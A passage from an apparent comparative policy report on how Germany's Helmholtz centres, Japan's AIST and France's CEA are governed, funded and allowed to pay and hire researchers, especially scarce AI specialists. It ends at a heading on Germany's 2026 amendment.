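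Helmholtz centres are probably less exposed to this problem than other German research bodies. To give a centre extra money, the federal government needs the consent of only the states involved. For the Max Planck Society or the Fraunhofer Society, the rules in force when officials drafted the reform required the consent of all 16 states. Founding a centre in one willing state is therefore easier than changing a scheme that all the states share.

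The evidence on regional favouritism is mixed. The 14 founding members have their headquarters in 11 of the 16 states, which looks like a wide spread for a small number of very large institutions. Each state has a reason to want a centre, since every 10 million euros it contributes brings in 90 million from the federal budget. But many of the sites go back to old reactor centres and laboratories, so their geographic spread alone can't show that regional bargaining determined the locations.

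The system has not spread research money evenly among the states either. The federal government compensates states whose net inflow of joint research funding per inhabitant is less than 95% of the national average. In 2025 it paid nine states a total of 327 million euros. North Rhine-Westphalia received the most, even though Jülich and DLR are both based there.

In principle, these payments allow ministers to put a laboratory where the best staff are and compensate the states that lose out. But they cover only 35% of the shortfall below the 95% line. A state that wins a new centre with 90 million euros of federal funding would lose at most about a third of that sum in compensation, so it still has a strong incentive to compete for the site.

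## Japan's incorporated administrative agencies and AIST's designated status

AIST is an *incorporated administrative agency*, a Japanese public body with its own legal personality that carries out state tasks under a minister's objectives. While Germany's research centres have five different legal forms, Japan wrote one general law for all its agencies, from archives to laboratories, and then gave each a short law of its own that sets its name, purpose and field of work. The uniform rules suited research badly, and Parliament has changed AIST's terms several times since.

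### The 1999 law and the ministry laboratories

Japan's parliament passed the *Act on General Rules for Incorporated Administrative Agencies* in July 1999. Japanese Law Translation's version, which includes amendments up to 2014, defines the agencies' work as public work that the state doesn't have to do itself, but that private firms might do badly or that a single body has to do alone. Geological surveys and measurement standards are examples. Few firms would pay to map every fault in Japan, but a minister doesn't need to run the survey. The law therefore has the minister decide what an agency should achieve and the agency plan how to do it.

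An agency is a corporation, whereas the ministry laboratories had been part of the state. The minister appoints its president and auditors, and the president appoints the other officers and the employees. Full-time government officials can't be officers, so a ministry can't put one of its civil servants in charge unless that person leaves the government. An agency's accounts generally follow corporate principles.

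The state kept tight control over the agencies' property and debt. An agency can borrow for short periods, up to a limit in its approved plan, but it can't take out long-term loans or issue bonds unless its own law allows it. If it no longer needs an important building that the state contributed, it has to return the building or sell it and pay the Treasury from the proceeds. The minister also approves its financial statements every year.

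AIST's own law followed in December 1999 and took effect on 6 January 2001. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology* (1999) includes amendments up to 2007. Employees of the laboratories under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) moved to AIST automatically unless they received another posting. AIST took over the state's rights and obligations in its field, and the land and buildings that came with them counted as the government's capital contribution. It could also use some state property free of charge. AIST therefore started with experienced staff and working laboratories, which a government can't easily arrange for a body in a completely new field.

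The law gives AIST five main tasks:

- research and development in the science and technology of mining and industry;
- geological surveys;
- measurement standards and the testing of measuring instruments;
- technical guidance and the spread of results;
- training people who can manage technology in companies.

AIST also carries out inspections under the Measurement Act. The law that sets AIST's tasks includes penal provisions for work outside them, but it defines those tasks using the broad term "mining and industry". As with CEA, the loose wording leaves room for new technologies.

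### From civil servants to agency employees

When AIST's researchers left the ministry in 2001, the institute became a separate employer, but they stayed in the civil service and kept the state's terms of employment. Their staff associations became unions under a special law for state enterprises and for agencies that employed civil servants.

That ended on 1 April 2005, when an amendment of June 2004 took effect. AIST's employees kept their jobs but lost their status as national public servants, and their unions came under the ordinary Labor Union Act. Under the transitional rules, years in the civil service counted towards AIST's retirement allowance, and employees who returned to a government job could count their years at AIST, unless AIST had already paid them an allowance for those years.

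The probable aim was to make hiring more flexible. Civil-service recruitment favours people who join young and stay, while a laboratory that works with industry also wants to hire mid-career engineers and people who will return to a company after a few years. The change gave AIST's researchers an employment status close to that of CEA's, who work under the labour code. It did not let AIST set salaries freely, since the general law still requires agencies to take civil-service pay into account.

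AIST's employees kept two obligations of public office. They may not disclose or misuse secrets from their work, even after they leave, and they count as public officials under the Penal Code, so the rules on bribing officials apply to them. A state can therefore take scientists out of the civil service and still hold them to an official's standard of honesty, which matters for any institute that sees companies' unreleased products.

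### Three classes and a new aim for research

For its first 14 years, AIST worked under the same kind of objectives as every other agency, including the quality of services to citizens, efficiency and finances. These are awkward criteria for judging a laboratory because savings show up within a year, but a new material may take a decade to prove useful. An institute that drops a risky project also looks more efficient immediately.

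In a 2004 letter to the prime minister about the National Archives, *独立行政法人の主要な事務及び事業の改廃に関する勧告の方向性について*, the government-wide evaluation committee (政策評価・独立行政法人評価委員会) asked for objectives as strict and specific as those of agencies that had once been special public corporations. This may have been reasonable for an archive, which knows roughly how many documents it will receive. A research institute can't promise a discovery by a certain date, so strict targets tend to push it towards things it can count, such as costs, patents and contracts.

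Parliament first tried to improve conditions for research without changing the system of agencies. Under the 2008 *Act on Improving the Capacity, and the Efficient Promotion of Research* (Japanese Law Translation), research agencies, universities and businesses were to consider what excellent researchers could get abroad and offer them more where necessary. The government was to remove unreasonable obstacles to inviting such people to Japan.

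The outline of a later amendment, *研究開発力強化法改正案の概要*, called for a new type of research corporation that would take account of the nature of research and allow management of the highest international standard. The amendment also let AIST and two funding agencies make investments, which helps an institute to back companies that use its technology. It doubled from five to ten years the time before researchers on fixed-term contracts gained the right to a permanent contract. This gives a project more time, but leaves some researchers without job security for longer.

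In 2014 Parliament amended the general law and divided the agencies into three classes.

| | Agency managed under medium-term objectives | National research and development agency | Agency engaged in administrative execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of objectives | 3 to 5 years | 5 to 7 years | 1 year |
| Main aim | Good and varied services to the public | The greatest possible research results | Accurate and reliable execution of state tasks |
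| Independence from the state | Some | Some | Little; the state gives close instructions |
| Staff | Agency employees | Agency employees | Civil servants |

AIST became a national research and development agency when the new system started in 2015. The minister now has to set objectives for "maximization" of research results, which come before the objectives for efficiency and finances that are still required. AIST's *令和８年度計画* (2026), its plan for the year from April 2026, follows the same order and opens with maximising research results.

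The new aim is of limited use as a target because nobody can show that an institute's results are as great as possible. It is more useful for settling conflicts. If a project costs more than planned but is going well, AIST can argue that the law puts results first. Under the old objectives, it would have had to present the research as a service to citizens.

Longer objectives probably matter at least as much. A project has up to seven years before the minister replaces the objectives, although the minister can revise them earlier. The president also stays longer, because the president of a research agency now normally serves until the objectives expire, whereas AIST's original law gave officers two-year terms. A president who expects to stay for five years has more reason to start a slow project. When the period lasts six or seven years, however, the minister can give the first president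 a shorter term of three or four.

The amendment also gave scientists a bigger part in supervision. Before setting objectives or evaluating research, the minister has to consult a council on research and development. Foreign nationals can hold up to a fifth of the council's seats but can't chair it. The cabinet-level Council for Science, Technology and Innovation drafts the part of the government's evaluation guidelines that deals with research.

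But before each period ends, the minister must review whether even a research agency and its work are still necessary, and must close the agency, transfer its work or take other measures if the review calls for them. CEA and the Helmholtz centres also face hard reviews, but French and German law don't routinely require a review of whether the whole institution should exist. In practice the threat to AIST seems small, since it has come through five such transitions and began its sixth period in fiscal 2025.

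### What designation adds

The 2014 amendment gave all the research agencies the same aim, whatever their field. The government wanted a few of them to compete with the best institutes in the world, and in 2016 it proposed a special law for *designated national research and development agencies*. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, *特定国立研究開発法人による研究開発等の促進に関する特別措置法案要綱*, names three: AIST, the natural-science institute RIKEN and the National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS). The government judged from their record and organisation that they had a reasonable chance of producing world-class results. The outline set 1 October 2016 as the starting date.

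The list of three designated agencies could change, because the law requires the government to review the system at a suitable time, including which agencies belong to it. The Cabinet's science plan of March 2026 still treats them as a separate group at the core of Japanese innovation, and its chapter on research agencies proposes no additions or removals.

For AIST, designation has the following effects:

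- **Objectives.** The METI minister has to base AIST's objectives on a basic policy for all designated agencies. The prime minister drafts this policy after hearing the science council, and the Cabinet adopts it.
- **Evaluation.** The science council's opinion also has to feed into the objectives themselves and into the minister's evaluation of the results.
- **Dismissal.** The minister can dismiss the president if the president's poor performance makes world-class results unlikely.
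- **Urgent demands.** The minister can demand action from AIST after a scientific breakthrough or another major change in science and technology, in Japan or abroad.
- **Pay.** AIST can set looser pay standards for people of outstanding international standing, and the treatment of its researchers should reflect how experts abroad rate their work.
- **Allowance for the nature of research.** When the government reviews AIST or applies the general law to it, it always has to bear in mind the special character of research, including international competition.

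The first four items mostly increase supervision of AIST, while the last two give it more freedom. The Cabinet Office's *特定国立研究開発法人特別措置法の概要*, a one-page summary of the law, presents the measures as combining stronger governance with stronger research capacity. It also describes research as special because it takes a long time, has uncertain and unpredictable results, and needs specialist knowledge. Officials who accept that description should be slower to punish a failed project, but the law lets them decide how much allowance to make.

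Under the general law, AIST answers mainly to METI, whose interests are industrial. The science council, which the prime minister chairs, advises on science policy across all the ministries. Its role means that someone can press for research that matters to the country but has little to do with METI's current priorities. But AIST then has to satisfy both the council and METI, which may disagree.

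The dismissal rule also goes beyond the general law, which already let a minister remove a president who broke the duties of the post or whose poor work had made the agency's performance worse. At a designated agency, the minister could in principle dismiss a president who keeps performance steady and respectable but short of the world's best. This may encourage ambition, but it also makes the president more dependent on the minister's opinion of what counts as world class.

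The power to make urgent demands helps when long-term objectives become outdated. If AIST's objectives run for seven years and a new technology appears in the second, the minister can revise them only after consulting the evaluation committee and the research council. A demand is more direct. A sudden advance in AI capabilities would plausibly justify one, since the outline refers broadly to marked changes in science and technology. However, the outline doesn't provide money for such demands, so unless METI pays for the extra work, AIST has to take people and equipment from other work.

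Designation brings prestige and the attention of the prime minister's council. This may help when ministries negotiate their budgets, but it doesn't guarantee a larger operating grant.

### Operating grants, evaluations and the government's reply

The main criticism of the agency system is that the government took back much of the autonomy it had granted, through yearly cuts to operating grants and several layers of evaluation.

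Japan provides institutional funding through *operating grants*. The general law lets the government pay all or part of what an agency needs "within the scope of the budget", but sets no minimum. Every research agency's objectives and plan must also address efficiency. An agency must therefore plan for savings without knowing how much money it will get in later years.

If a government cuts an agency's grant by 1% a year, the agency gets about 7% less money after seven years. If prices also rise by 2% a year, the grant buys about 19% less. Over the same seven years, the 3% annual increase that German governments have promised the Helmholtz centres as a group would raise their funding by 23% before inflation.

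Such cuts affect an institute's autonomy because they push it towards external revenue, and so towards questions set by others. AIST's president, Kazuhiko Ishimura, wants the institute to grow in its sixth period through a balance of operating grants, competitive funding and private money. This is a sensible way to spread risk, but suggests that AIST doesn't expect to grow on its operating grant alone.

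A rising total budget doesn't refute the criticism either, because much of it can be money for facilities, as at AIST in fiscal 2024. Such money can pay for a building or a computer but does little to keep a geologist employed for 20 years.

The rules on savings weaken the reward for good management. An agency needs the minister's approval to spend a surplus on the purposes in its plan. Under its law as amended to 2007, AIST could carry reserves into the next period only up to an amount the METI minister approved after consulting the finance minister. A laboratory director who saved for a new instrument therefore couldn't be sure of keeping the money.

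The law requires so many evaluations that the complaint about them is easy to understand. Every year AIST has to assess itself and publish a report within three months. The research council then gives its opinion, and the minister evaluates AIST's performance for the year. Towards the end of each multi-year period, the minister also evaluates the whole period and sends the result to a committee of up to ten part-time members at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. That committee can recommend ending some of AIST's main activities and can take the matter to the prime minister. Because AIST is a designated agency, the science council is involved as well. If a president's term ends partway through a period, the law requires another evaluation of that president's years in office.

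Some of this oversight is hard to avoid when an institute spends so much public money, and the research council at least gives scientists a say. But the reviews partly repeat each other. A weak project can come up in AIST's own report, the minister's yearly evaluation and the review of the whole period, and each round takes time from people who could be doing research. The minister can order improvements after any evaluation, so AIST can't treat the yearly one as a formality.

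The government doesn't accept that agencies have lost their autonomy. The Cabinet Office's *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026), the five-year science plan that the Cabinet adopted on 27 March, lists the research agency system of 2015 among the reforms that gave research organisations more independence. But the plan supports much of the critics' case on funding. In it, the government promises to rethink operating grants, secure basic funding and support research that has no obvious use yet. It will also consider letting agencies build up their own income and decide how to spend it on equipment and good researchers.

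The plan's main reason for concern is Japan's fall from fourth to 13th place in the number of papers in the most-cited 10%, which it links partly to the difficulty of sustaining long-term basic research. The ranking covers the whole country, and universities produce a large share of the papers, so it can't show that the agency rules held AIST back. But the decline explains why the government has become more willing to pay for steady research.

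*研究開発法人等の技術シーズの徹底した社会実装* (2026), published the same month by the Cabinet Office, MEXT (the education and science ministry) and METI, is more specific about the agencies. It calls for stable support for their basic research because prices and wages are rising. It also acknowledges that their procedures for buying expensive equipment are complicated and slow, which suggests that incorporation didn't free them from the kind of purchasing rules that CEA largely avoids. Half of the agencies' facilities will reach the end of their planned life by 2048, and many of those will need replacing at about the same time.

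To help pay for this, the three ministries want more agencies to use a scheme that lets an agency keep up to 100% of the profit from its own income and carry it over into the next period. The agency must first get the profit certified as the result of good management. The scheme would reward AIST for its work with companies but do much less for fields such as earthquake geology, which produce little that can be sold.

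In the science plan, the government promises to revise the national research evaluation guidelines during fiscal 2026 so that evaluators rely less on numbers. That could make the reviews fairer, but it wouldn't reduce how many there are.

The two documents promise support without giving amounts for AIST. In return, the government wants to write national tasks, such as economic security, into the agencies' objectives and to request research that follows from national strategy. If it does both, AIST may get steadier funding but have less say over how to spend it.

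## Pay and posts at CEA and AIST

CEA's engineers have private-law contracts, and AIST's researchers stopped being civil servants in 2005, so both bodies can set their own salary scales. They also need the money to pay those salaries and permission to fill the posts before they can hire whoever they want.

Suppose a public laboratory wants to hire a machine-learning engineer who asks for 100,000 euros a year. If civil-service scales stop at 70,000, the laboratory needs the right to exceed them. It also has to fund her salary and social contributions for as long as she stays, and if most of its income is a fixed state grant, it has to take that money from other spending. If the state limits its headcount, it also needs a vacant post.

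A research body that leaves the civil service gains only the right to set salaries. Its state grant doesn't increase with the new contracts, and a parliament can limit the number of private-law employees as easily as the number of officials. An old agreement with the unions or a duty to compare pay with the civil service may also limit its freedom to set salaries.

### A grid built on engineering schools

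The best evidence on CEA comes from the October 2025 evaluation by Hcéres. Joël Mesot, the president of ETH Zurich, led its committee of ten outside experts, most of them heads or senior managers of research bodies. Four members visited the Cadarache centre in December 2024, and the committee met CEA's managers and staff in Paris in March 2025. The evaluation covers 2019 to 2023, and only its staffing figures include CEA's military side. The committee worked partly from CEA's own report on itself, so CEA's managers probably would not dispute the committee's criticism of pay.

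CEA's salary grid, which is part of its company agreement, is more than 20 years old. It ties pay heavily to a person's degree, and especially to which engineering school they attended, throughout their career. Two engineers who do the same job equally well can still earn different salaries 15 years after graduating. This seems a particularly poor way to set pay in AI, where someone may have learned to train large models at a start-up, long after leaving school.

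CEA has persistent trouble hiring in computing, cybersecurity, AI and occupational medicine, and the committee blames uncompetitive pay. Managers also know that they offer technicians too little.

CEA has tried to improve pay within its grid. All staff got general raises in 2022 and 2023 because of inflation. CEA also raised starting pay by 5.7% for *cadres*, who include engineers and researchers as well as managers, and by 11% for everyone else. French consumer prices rose by about 10% over those two years, so if the 5.7% already includes the general raises, a young engineer's first salary probably bought less than before. Raising starting pay also added considerable costs beyond the recruits' own salaries, because CEA had to give raises to some existing staff who had joined with the same degree and no experience and would otherwise have earned less than the newcomers.

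The same problem makes the grid hard to replace. A new grid with no extra funding would have to slow some people's raises to pay for others', and the unions would be unlikely to agree to that. The committee concluded that staff would accept a thorough reform only if the state added money, and it addressed its recommendation to both the state and CEA. In Hcéres' *Rapport d'évaluation du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique et aux énergies alternatives (CEA)* (2021), an earlier committee had already called for a rethink of pay policy because it had hardly changed in years, and had recommended targeted incentives. The supervising ministries refused even a small pay concession in June 2026, so they seem unlikely to finance a whole new grid soon.

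### Few resignations, weak hiring

In 2023, 1.2% of CEA's 17,104 permanent employees resigned, or roughly 200 people. About 6% leave each year in total, so most departures have other causes, such as retirement. The low resignation rate seems inconsistent with the claim that CEA pays too little.

Part of the explanation is that the resignation rate covers only people who accepted CEA's offer, and so excludes, for example, an AI engineer who turned it down for a better-paid job. Those who join have already decided that they can live with the salary, and perhaps that they care more about the work.

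CEA also treats people better after they join. According to Hcéres, managers follow each employee's promotions closely, which partly makes up for low starting pay. Staff can work from home up to 100 days a year. The Hcéres committee found that staff were proud to work at CEA and that the young researchers it met were mostly very satisfied, though it probably met few people who had turned down jobs there.

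An average for the whole organisation can also hide heavy losses in a small field. If CEA had 300 AI specialists and 15% of them resigned in a year, losing those 45 people would seriously harm its AI research but add less than 0.3 percentage points to the overall resignation rate. The evaluation doesn't give a separate rate for AI staff, so the 1.2% figure doesn't show that CEA is good at keeping them.

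Such a low rate also may not be healthy. In a field that changes as fast as AI, newcomers bring methods that existing staff haven't used. The committee lists low mobility, both internally and to and from other employers, among CEA's weaknesses.

### The employment ceiling

Better pay wouldn't give CEA more posts, because the French budget law sets an annual *employment ceiling*, the maximum number of staff it may employ. A single ceiling covers all CEA's civil activities and applies to private-law employees as it would to civil servants. It counts working time, so someone who works half-time all year, or full-time from July, takes up half a place that year.

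CEA was about 1.1% below its ceiling on posts in 2018, and by 2023 the gap was less than 0.3%. The committee praised the smaller gap as better management, but warned that the ceiling now fully constrains CEA and may well slow its research with partners.

A gap of 0.3% means only about 30 vacancies for every 10,000 posts. If 6% of staff leave each year, 600 of those posts fall vacant. CEA has cut its hiring time to just under three months, but if each post stood empty that long, about 150 would be vacant on average. To keep the number below 30, CEA has to fill posts within about 18 days or start recruiting before people leave. It can recruit early for a planned retirement, but it is unlikely to have ten free posts when a start-up closes and its whole AI team is looking for work.

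The ceiling has one exception, for fixed-term employees whose entire wage cost is covered by external revenue. If a company covers the full cost of two engineers for three years, for example, CEA can hire them on fixed-term contracts outside the ceiling. If the company covers 90% and CEA's grant pays the rest, both engineers count. An engineer also counts if CEA later makes them permanent. CEA has to verify the source of each salary, which takes a lot of administrative work.

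The ceiling on posts pushes CEA towards temporary jobs. An engineer on a company-funded contract can spend three years learning a difficult technique and then have to leave because there is no permanent post, even if CEA could afford to keep her. Until the end of 2021, companies could count their spending on research at CEA double when they claimed the research tax credit. The end of that rule reduced CEA's industrial income, which pays for many of these contracts outside the ceiling.

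The state has a reason to limit permanent posts, since a scientist hired at 30 may draw a salary for 35 years, long after the contract that justified the job has ended. CEA's permanent staff, including the military side, still grew by 5.1% under the ceiling between 2019 and 2023. But limiting staff costs instead would also protect the budget, and would let managers choose between two technicians and one expensive AI researcher. Hcéres asked only that the state and CEA relax the ceiling, in particular the rule on which contract staff are exempt.

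### AIST's pay and the civil-service comparison

AIST has a clear legal right to set salaries. Under the general law on agencies, as given by Japanese Law Translation, a research agency sets its own pay standards without the minister's approval, though it must notify the minister and publish them. It has to consider civil-service pay, pay in private firms, its own performance and the nature of the work. An agency whose staff are still civil servants has less freedom, because it must set pay "by making reference to" civil-service salaries and also consider the staff costs in its annual plan.

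AIST has had its own pay rules for permanent staff since its researchers left the civil service. Two decades later, their pay is still close to that of government researchers. AIST's pay disclosure for fiscal 2025 compares its staff with civil servants on an index where 100 means equal pay at the same age. AIST's researchers score 104.7, and its administrative and technical staff score 98.4. The average researcher is 48 and earns about 10.1 million yen (about 63,000 euros) a year, compared with an estimated 9.7 million yen in the civil service.

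AIST has to justify even this small difference. It says that it needs excellent people to compete internationally, and that 96.6% of its researchers have a master's degree or doctorate, compared with 81.6% of government researchers. The argument about degrees isn't very convincing, since adjusting the index for education as well as age lowers it only from 104.7 to 104.6. Either education explains almost none of the difference, or the adjustment doesn't separate doctorates from other degrees. METI accepted the explanation and called the pay level appropriate, but noted that the index had risen by 0.6 points in a year and promised to keep watching it.

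A duty to publish and explain pay is much weaker than a legal cap, but it probably still has a strong effect. A manager who wanted to pay AI researchers double would have to defend the result in a public document every year. AIST has its own pay rules but mostly follows the government's. In fiscal 2025 it raised its pay tables by about 3.3%, in line with the civil service, and it intends to keep following civil-service revisions.

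Money also limits what AIST can do. State funding made up 84% of its budgeted income for fiscal 2025. A 3.3% raise on a wage bill of about 28.7 billion yen costs nearly 950 million yen a year, enough to pay about 150 new PhDs at the advertised salary. AIST hired 151 researchers that year. If its operating grant doesn't rise with wages, it must hire fewer people or cut something else to pay for the raise.

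AIST's starting pay is about the same as other employers'. A new PhD gets a base salary of 316,000 yen a month, compared with 313,000 in the civil service and an average of about 300,500 at private firms with at least 500 employees. A new researcher with a master's degree gets 263,900 yen, about 6% less than at those firms. However, the private average covers all kinds of research, so it is a poor guide to what an AI company would offer.

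### Permanent, temporary and shared posts

AIST advertises three main kinds of research job. *Type B* is permanent, *Type C* depends on an external project, and *Type D* is a fixed-term job for highly qualified scientists.

| | Type B | Type C | Type D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Until retirement | Up to 5 years, renewable if the project continues | Up to 5 years; AIST can rehire once |
| Advertised yearly pay | About ¥6.3 million (€39,000) for a new PhD aged 28 | From ¥6.8 million (€42,500) | From ¥7.2 million (€45,000) |
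| Yearly raise | Yes | No | No |
| Performance pay or bonus | Two bonuses a year | Two bonuses a year, except on an annual salary | Part of the annual salary depends on performance |
| Route to a permanent job | Already permanent | No tenure review | For "outstanding research scientists", after a screening |

A Type D researcher earns at least 14% more at the start than a new PhD in a permanent job, partly to compensate for the risk. But permanent staff get a raise every year, and AIST's senior researchers average 9 million yen in their mid-forties. A young scientist who plans to stay in public research would probably prefer the permanent job, while Type D suits someone who wants to return to industry after a few years.

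Type C resembles CEA's exempt fixed-term jobs in that outside money pays for someone whose job depends on one project, but the reason for it is different. The general law's chapter on research agencies' staff contains no employment ceiling, so the main limit on AIST's permanent hiring is probably whether it can count on having the money in 20 years. AIST's managers can therefore move money from equipment or temporary staff to permanent posts, which CEA's managers can't do.

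AIST can also keep older experts at lower pay. It is raising the retirement age in steps to 65 by fiscal 2031. At 60, staff give up management posts and move to a pay scale set at 70% of the old one. Keeping them still leaves less money for new staff.

AIST is slow to hire for permanent posts. In the first round of 2026, applications closed on 7 May, final results were due in mid-August and the jobs start on 1 April 2027. A candidate with an offer from an AI company is unlikely to wait 11 months. AIST fills Type C jobs and some Type D jobs all year round, with about a month between application and interview and another month before the second stage. Most of the people it can hire quickly therefore have no guarantee of a permanent job.

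In a *cross-appointment*, a researcher has two employers, such as AIST and a university or company, and each pays for its share of her time. This could be attractive for AI, because AIST would need to match only part of a high salary and the researcher would keep up with work elsewhere. It also creates the same conflict of interest as borrowing staff, especially if AIST has to judge the other employer's products.

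Pensions and retirement allowances can make cross-appointments difficult, since an allowance often depends on years of service with one employer. The 2008 research law, in Japanese Law Translation's version, requires agencies and national universities only to consider counting a researcher's years at both places or paying the allowance in instalments, and to consider leave for researchers who work with companies to bring their results into use. AIST's pay rules for fixed-term staff also cover some permanent employees on a "mixed salary", who probably have two employers. The pay disclosure doesn't count these employees separately, so it is hard to tell whether cross-appointments bring in many scarce specialists or only a few professors.

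### Special pay for top researchers

AIST seems to have made little use of the looser pay standards that its designated status allows for top researchers, at least among its permanent staff. Its disclosure for fiscal 2025 lists only two main changes to staff pay, higher pay tables and a slightly larger bonus, and both followed changes in the civil service. In the three research grades for which it gives a range, the highest salary was 14.4 million yen, or about 90,000 euros. These figures exclude fixed-term staff, so AIST may pay a few of them much more.

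AIST rewards good work through bonuses, which make up about 27% of an average researcher's pay. Below management level, performance determines nearly half of the bonus on average, and between 30% and 71% for individuals. This gives managers some room to reward a strong researcher, but not enough to double a salary.

AIST advertises research money to future leaders instead of a higher salary. An "outstanding research scientist" gets about 40 million yen (250,000 euros) in research funding for the whole fixed term and can then apply for a permanent job. That is a good offer for a young scientist who wants to run her own project. Spread over five years, however, it comes to 50,000 euros a year, enough for roughly one more junior researcher or a small amount of computing, but too little for much frontier AI research.

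The president's pay may also hold down AIST's highest salaries. Following a 2007 cabinet plan, AIST keeps the president's pay at about the level of a vice-minister, the highest career official in a ministry. The president received 25.3 million yen in fiscal 2025, or about 158,000 euros, while presidents of private firms with at least 3,000 employees averaged about 86 million yen. Part of the president's pay depends on a yearly grade from the METI minister, which can raise that part by half or cut it by at least half. The general law allows AIST to pay a researcher more than its president, but few public bodies would want to explain such a salary to their ministry. The most AIST could pay an AI specialist in practice is therefore probably well below what the law allows.

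## Germany's limit on public research pay and the 2012 Academic Freedom Act

German research centres face a stricter pay rule than AIST, which can pay more than the civil service if it explains why. Under the *ban on better pay* (Besserstellungsverbot), a body that accepts federal grants may not treat its staff better than comparable federal employees. The 2012 Academic Freedom Act makes an exception for researchers, but the extra money can't come from the German state.

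### Why the budget law caps salaries

Every year, parliament writes into the federal budget law a ban on paying staff more than comparable federal employees. The ban covers any body with federal institutional funding, as well as any body that gets only project grants if public grants pay for more than half of its total spending. A collective agreement, the TVöD, sets the pay of comparable federal employees, so its scale is in practice the upper limit for most staff at a Helmholtz centre.

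The federal government explained the ban in its reply to the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes zur Flexibilisierung* (2025), a bill from the chamber that represents the state governments. It said the ban protects public budgets and follows from the principle that a grant should cover only what the recipient can't pay for itself. For example, if an institute needs 10 million euros a year and earns 3 million from companies, the state pays the other 7 million. If the institute spends 1 million of its earnings on higher salaries, it has to cut its research or ask the state for 8 million. This is why the ban normally also covers salaries paid from private money.

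The argument is weaker if higher pay brings in money. A well-known researcher may win contracts that the institute wouldn't otherwise get, and these could cover her bonus. But the ban probably also helps by preventing institutes from using taxpayers' money to bid against each other, and against the ministries, for the same specialists.

According to the Bundesrat, if an institute's director earns more than the pay scale allows without permission, the whole institute risks exclusion from federal research programmes. An institute with compelling reasons can apply for an individual exemption. For project grants, the responsible ministry has decided on these applications since 2024. The process is slow and uncertain, but an exemption lets the institute use German public money for the extra pay.

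The ban sets no minimum pay. Most German research organisations outside the universities have no binding collective agreement and apply the TVöD voluntarily, through a clause in employment contracts. In a statement to parliament for the education union GEW, *Stellungnahme der Gewerkschaft Erziehung und Wissenschaft*, Keller (2026) points out that doctoral researchers usually get contracts without this clause. Many of them earn 65% of the normal salary for full-time work.

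### What the 2012 Act covers

The Academic Freedom Act of 5 December 2012 loosened the budget rules for a fixed list of 11 organisations. The list includes the Helmholtz centres, the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, the Leibniz institutes, the German Research Foundation (DFG), two national academies and several smaller bodies. The Act does not cover universities or the federal departmental research institutes, which work directly for ministries, although the cabinet decided in May 2012 to seek similar freedoms for those institutes.

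Under ordinary budget rules, a public body receives separate sums for different purposes and normally loses what it hasn't spent by the end of the year. The Act lets the listed organisations move money between running costs and investment more easily and carry some of it into the next year. If a supplier delivers a 5-million-euro computer in February instead of December, a Helmholtz centre can still pay for it. Without this freedom, it might have to buy something less useful by the end of December to avoid losing the money.

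The centres can also largely do without a binding list of posts, so they don't face an employment ceiling like CEA's. A centre can usually decide how many people to hire within its approved budget plan.

Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, has been sceptical of the carry-overs. Parliament votes on spending every year, so large balances from earlier years weaken its control, and the money can sit unused. The objection is reasonable, but a strict year-end deadline also wastes money. A cap on each centre's carry-overs would probably solve most of the problem.

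Other provisions make it easier for the listed organisations to buy shares in companies and manage their own building projects. The building provisions matter because a centre may need a new computing hall sooner than the usual procedure allows. In 2026 the DFG still wanted faster spin-offs and building projects, according to the Lobbyregister's *Novellierung des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetz* (2026). The government's reform bill that year dealt only with pay.

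### The exact limits of section 4

Section 4 of the Act lets an organisation on the list pay researchers more than comparable federal employees. Before the 2026 reform, the extra money could not come "directly or indirectly" from German public funds. The Bundesrat names private and foreign grants, commercial earnings, donations and private assets as possible sources. A centre could therefore use its earnings from an industrial contract, but not a federal project grant. The word "indirectly" probably also ruled out a federal grant that reached the centre through a company.

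The restriction applies only to the part of the salary above the pay scale. If the scale gives a researcher 90,000 euros and the centre wants to pay her 120,000, it can take the first 90,000 from its institutional funding but needs the other 30,000 from a permitted source every year.

Section 4 covers scientists and other staff who contribute substantially to planning, preparing, carrying out or evaluating research projects. The federal government excludes employees with general administrative, infrastructure or support tasks. An engineer who builds software for an experiment would probably qualify, while one who maintains the centre's general computer systems probably wouldn't. This is awkward for AI research, which needs both kinds of engineer and has to compete with companies to hire them.

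The exemption also applies only if the yearly budget law allows it. The 2026 law does, but Parliament could leave the permission out of a later one. That seems unlikely after so many years, though a centre can't be completely sure that a bonus it promises for ten years will remain legal.

Even when extra pay is permitted, it leaves less money for research, as the Bundesrat acknowledges, so public funders may have to make up the difference. The organisations also have to report on how they use their freedoms, and the bill's supporters expected funders to be able to refuse a grant if pay rose too far above the scale.

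### Few organisations use the exemption

The research organisations value section 4 but have mostly not used it, according to the Joint Science Conference's monitoring report for 2025, which Keller quotes. Only Fraunhofer reported paying people this way, giving 180 managers bonuses from third-party money to recruit or retain them. This shows that an organisation can use the exemption for more than a few star scientists, though not how many of the managers would have left without the bonus.

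Keller takes the low use as evidence that Germany doesn't need to extend section 4. Another explanation is that most organisations have too little money that qualifies. Public sources provide nearly 90% of the combined budget of Fraunhofer, Max Planck, Helmholtz and Leibniz. Fraunhofer, which specialises in applied research for companies, is better placed than the others. The Helmholtz centres get only about 3% of their budget from business, and they need much of that for the work the companies commissioned.

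The centres can also attract senior people by appointing them jointly with a university as professors, who can negotiate bonuses on top of their basic salary. This suits someone with a strong academic record, but it is less useful for an engineer who has spent ten years training models at a company and has hardly published.

Keller would rather solve the problem through collective bargaining. Since 2025, the budget law has allowed a collective agreement with a different rule to override part of the ban. A centre with its own agreement could therefore negotiate higher pay for scarce specialists, and in Keller's view section 4 would become unnecessary. The few Helmholtz centres that already have binding agreements include DESY, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Hereon, the materials and coastal centre in Geesthacht.

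GEW would gain members and influence from more bargaining, so its view isn't neutral, but the idea deserves attention because it doesn't depend on private money. The funders would still have control, since they would have to approve a budget plan that included the higher salaries. Other staff would probably ask for a raise too.

Pay is also only part of what a centre offers. In 2024, 58.7% of scientific employees in the main pay groups at the four large organisations, excluding doctoral researchers, had fixed-term contracts. In the lowest of these groups, the share was 80.8%. For a researcher in her thirties, a permanent job may be worth more than a bonus, and a centre can pay for it from institutional funding without any exemption. A state that wants to keep expertise for decades arguably has to reduce the share of fixed-term contracts first.

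### The 2026 amendment

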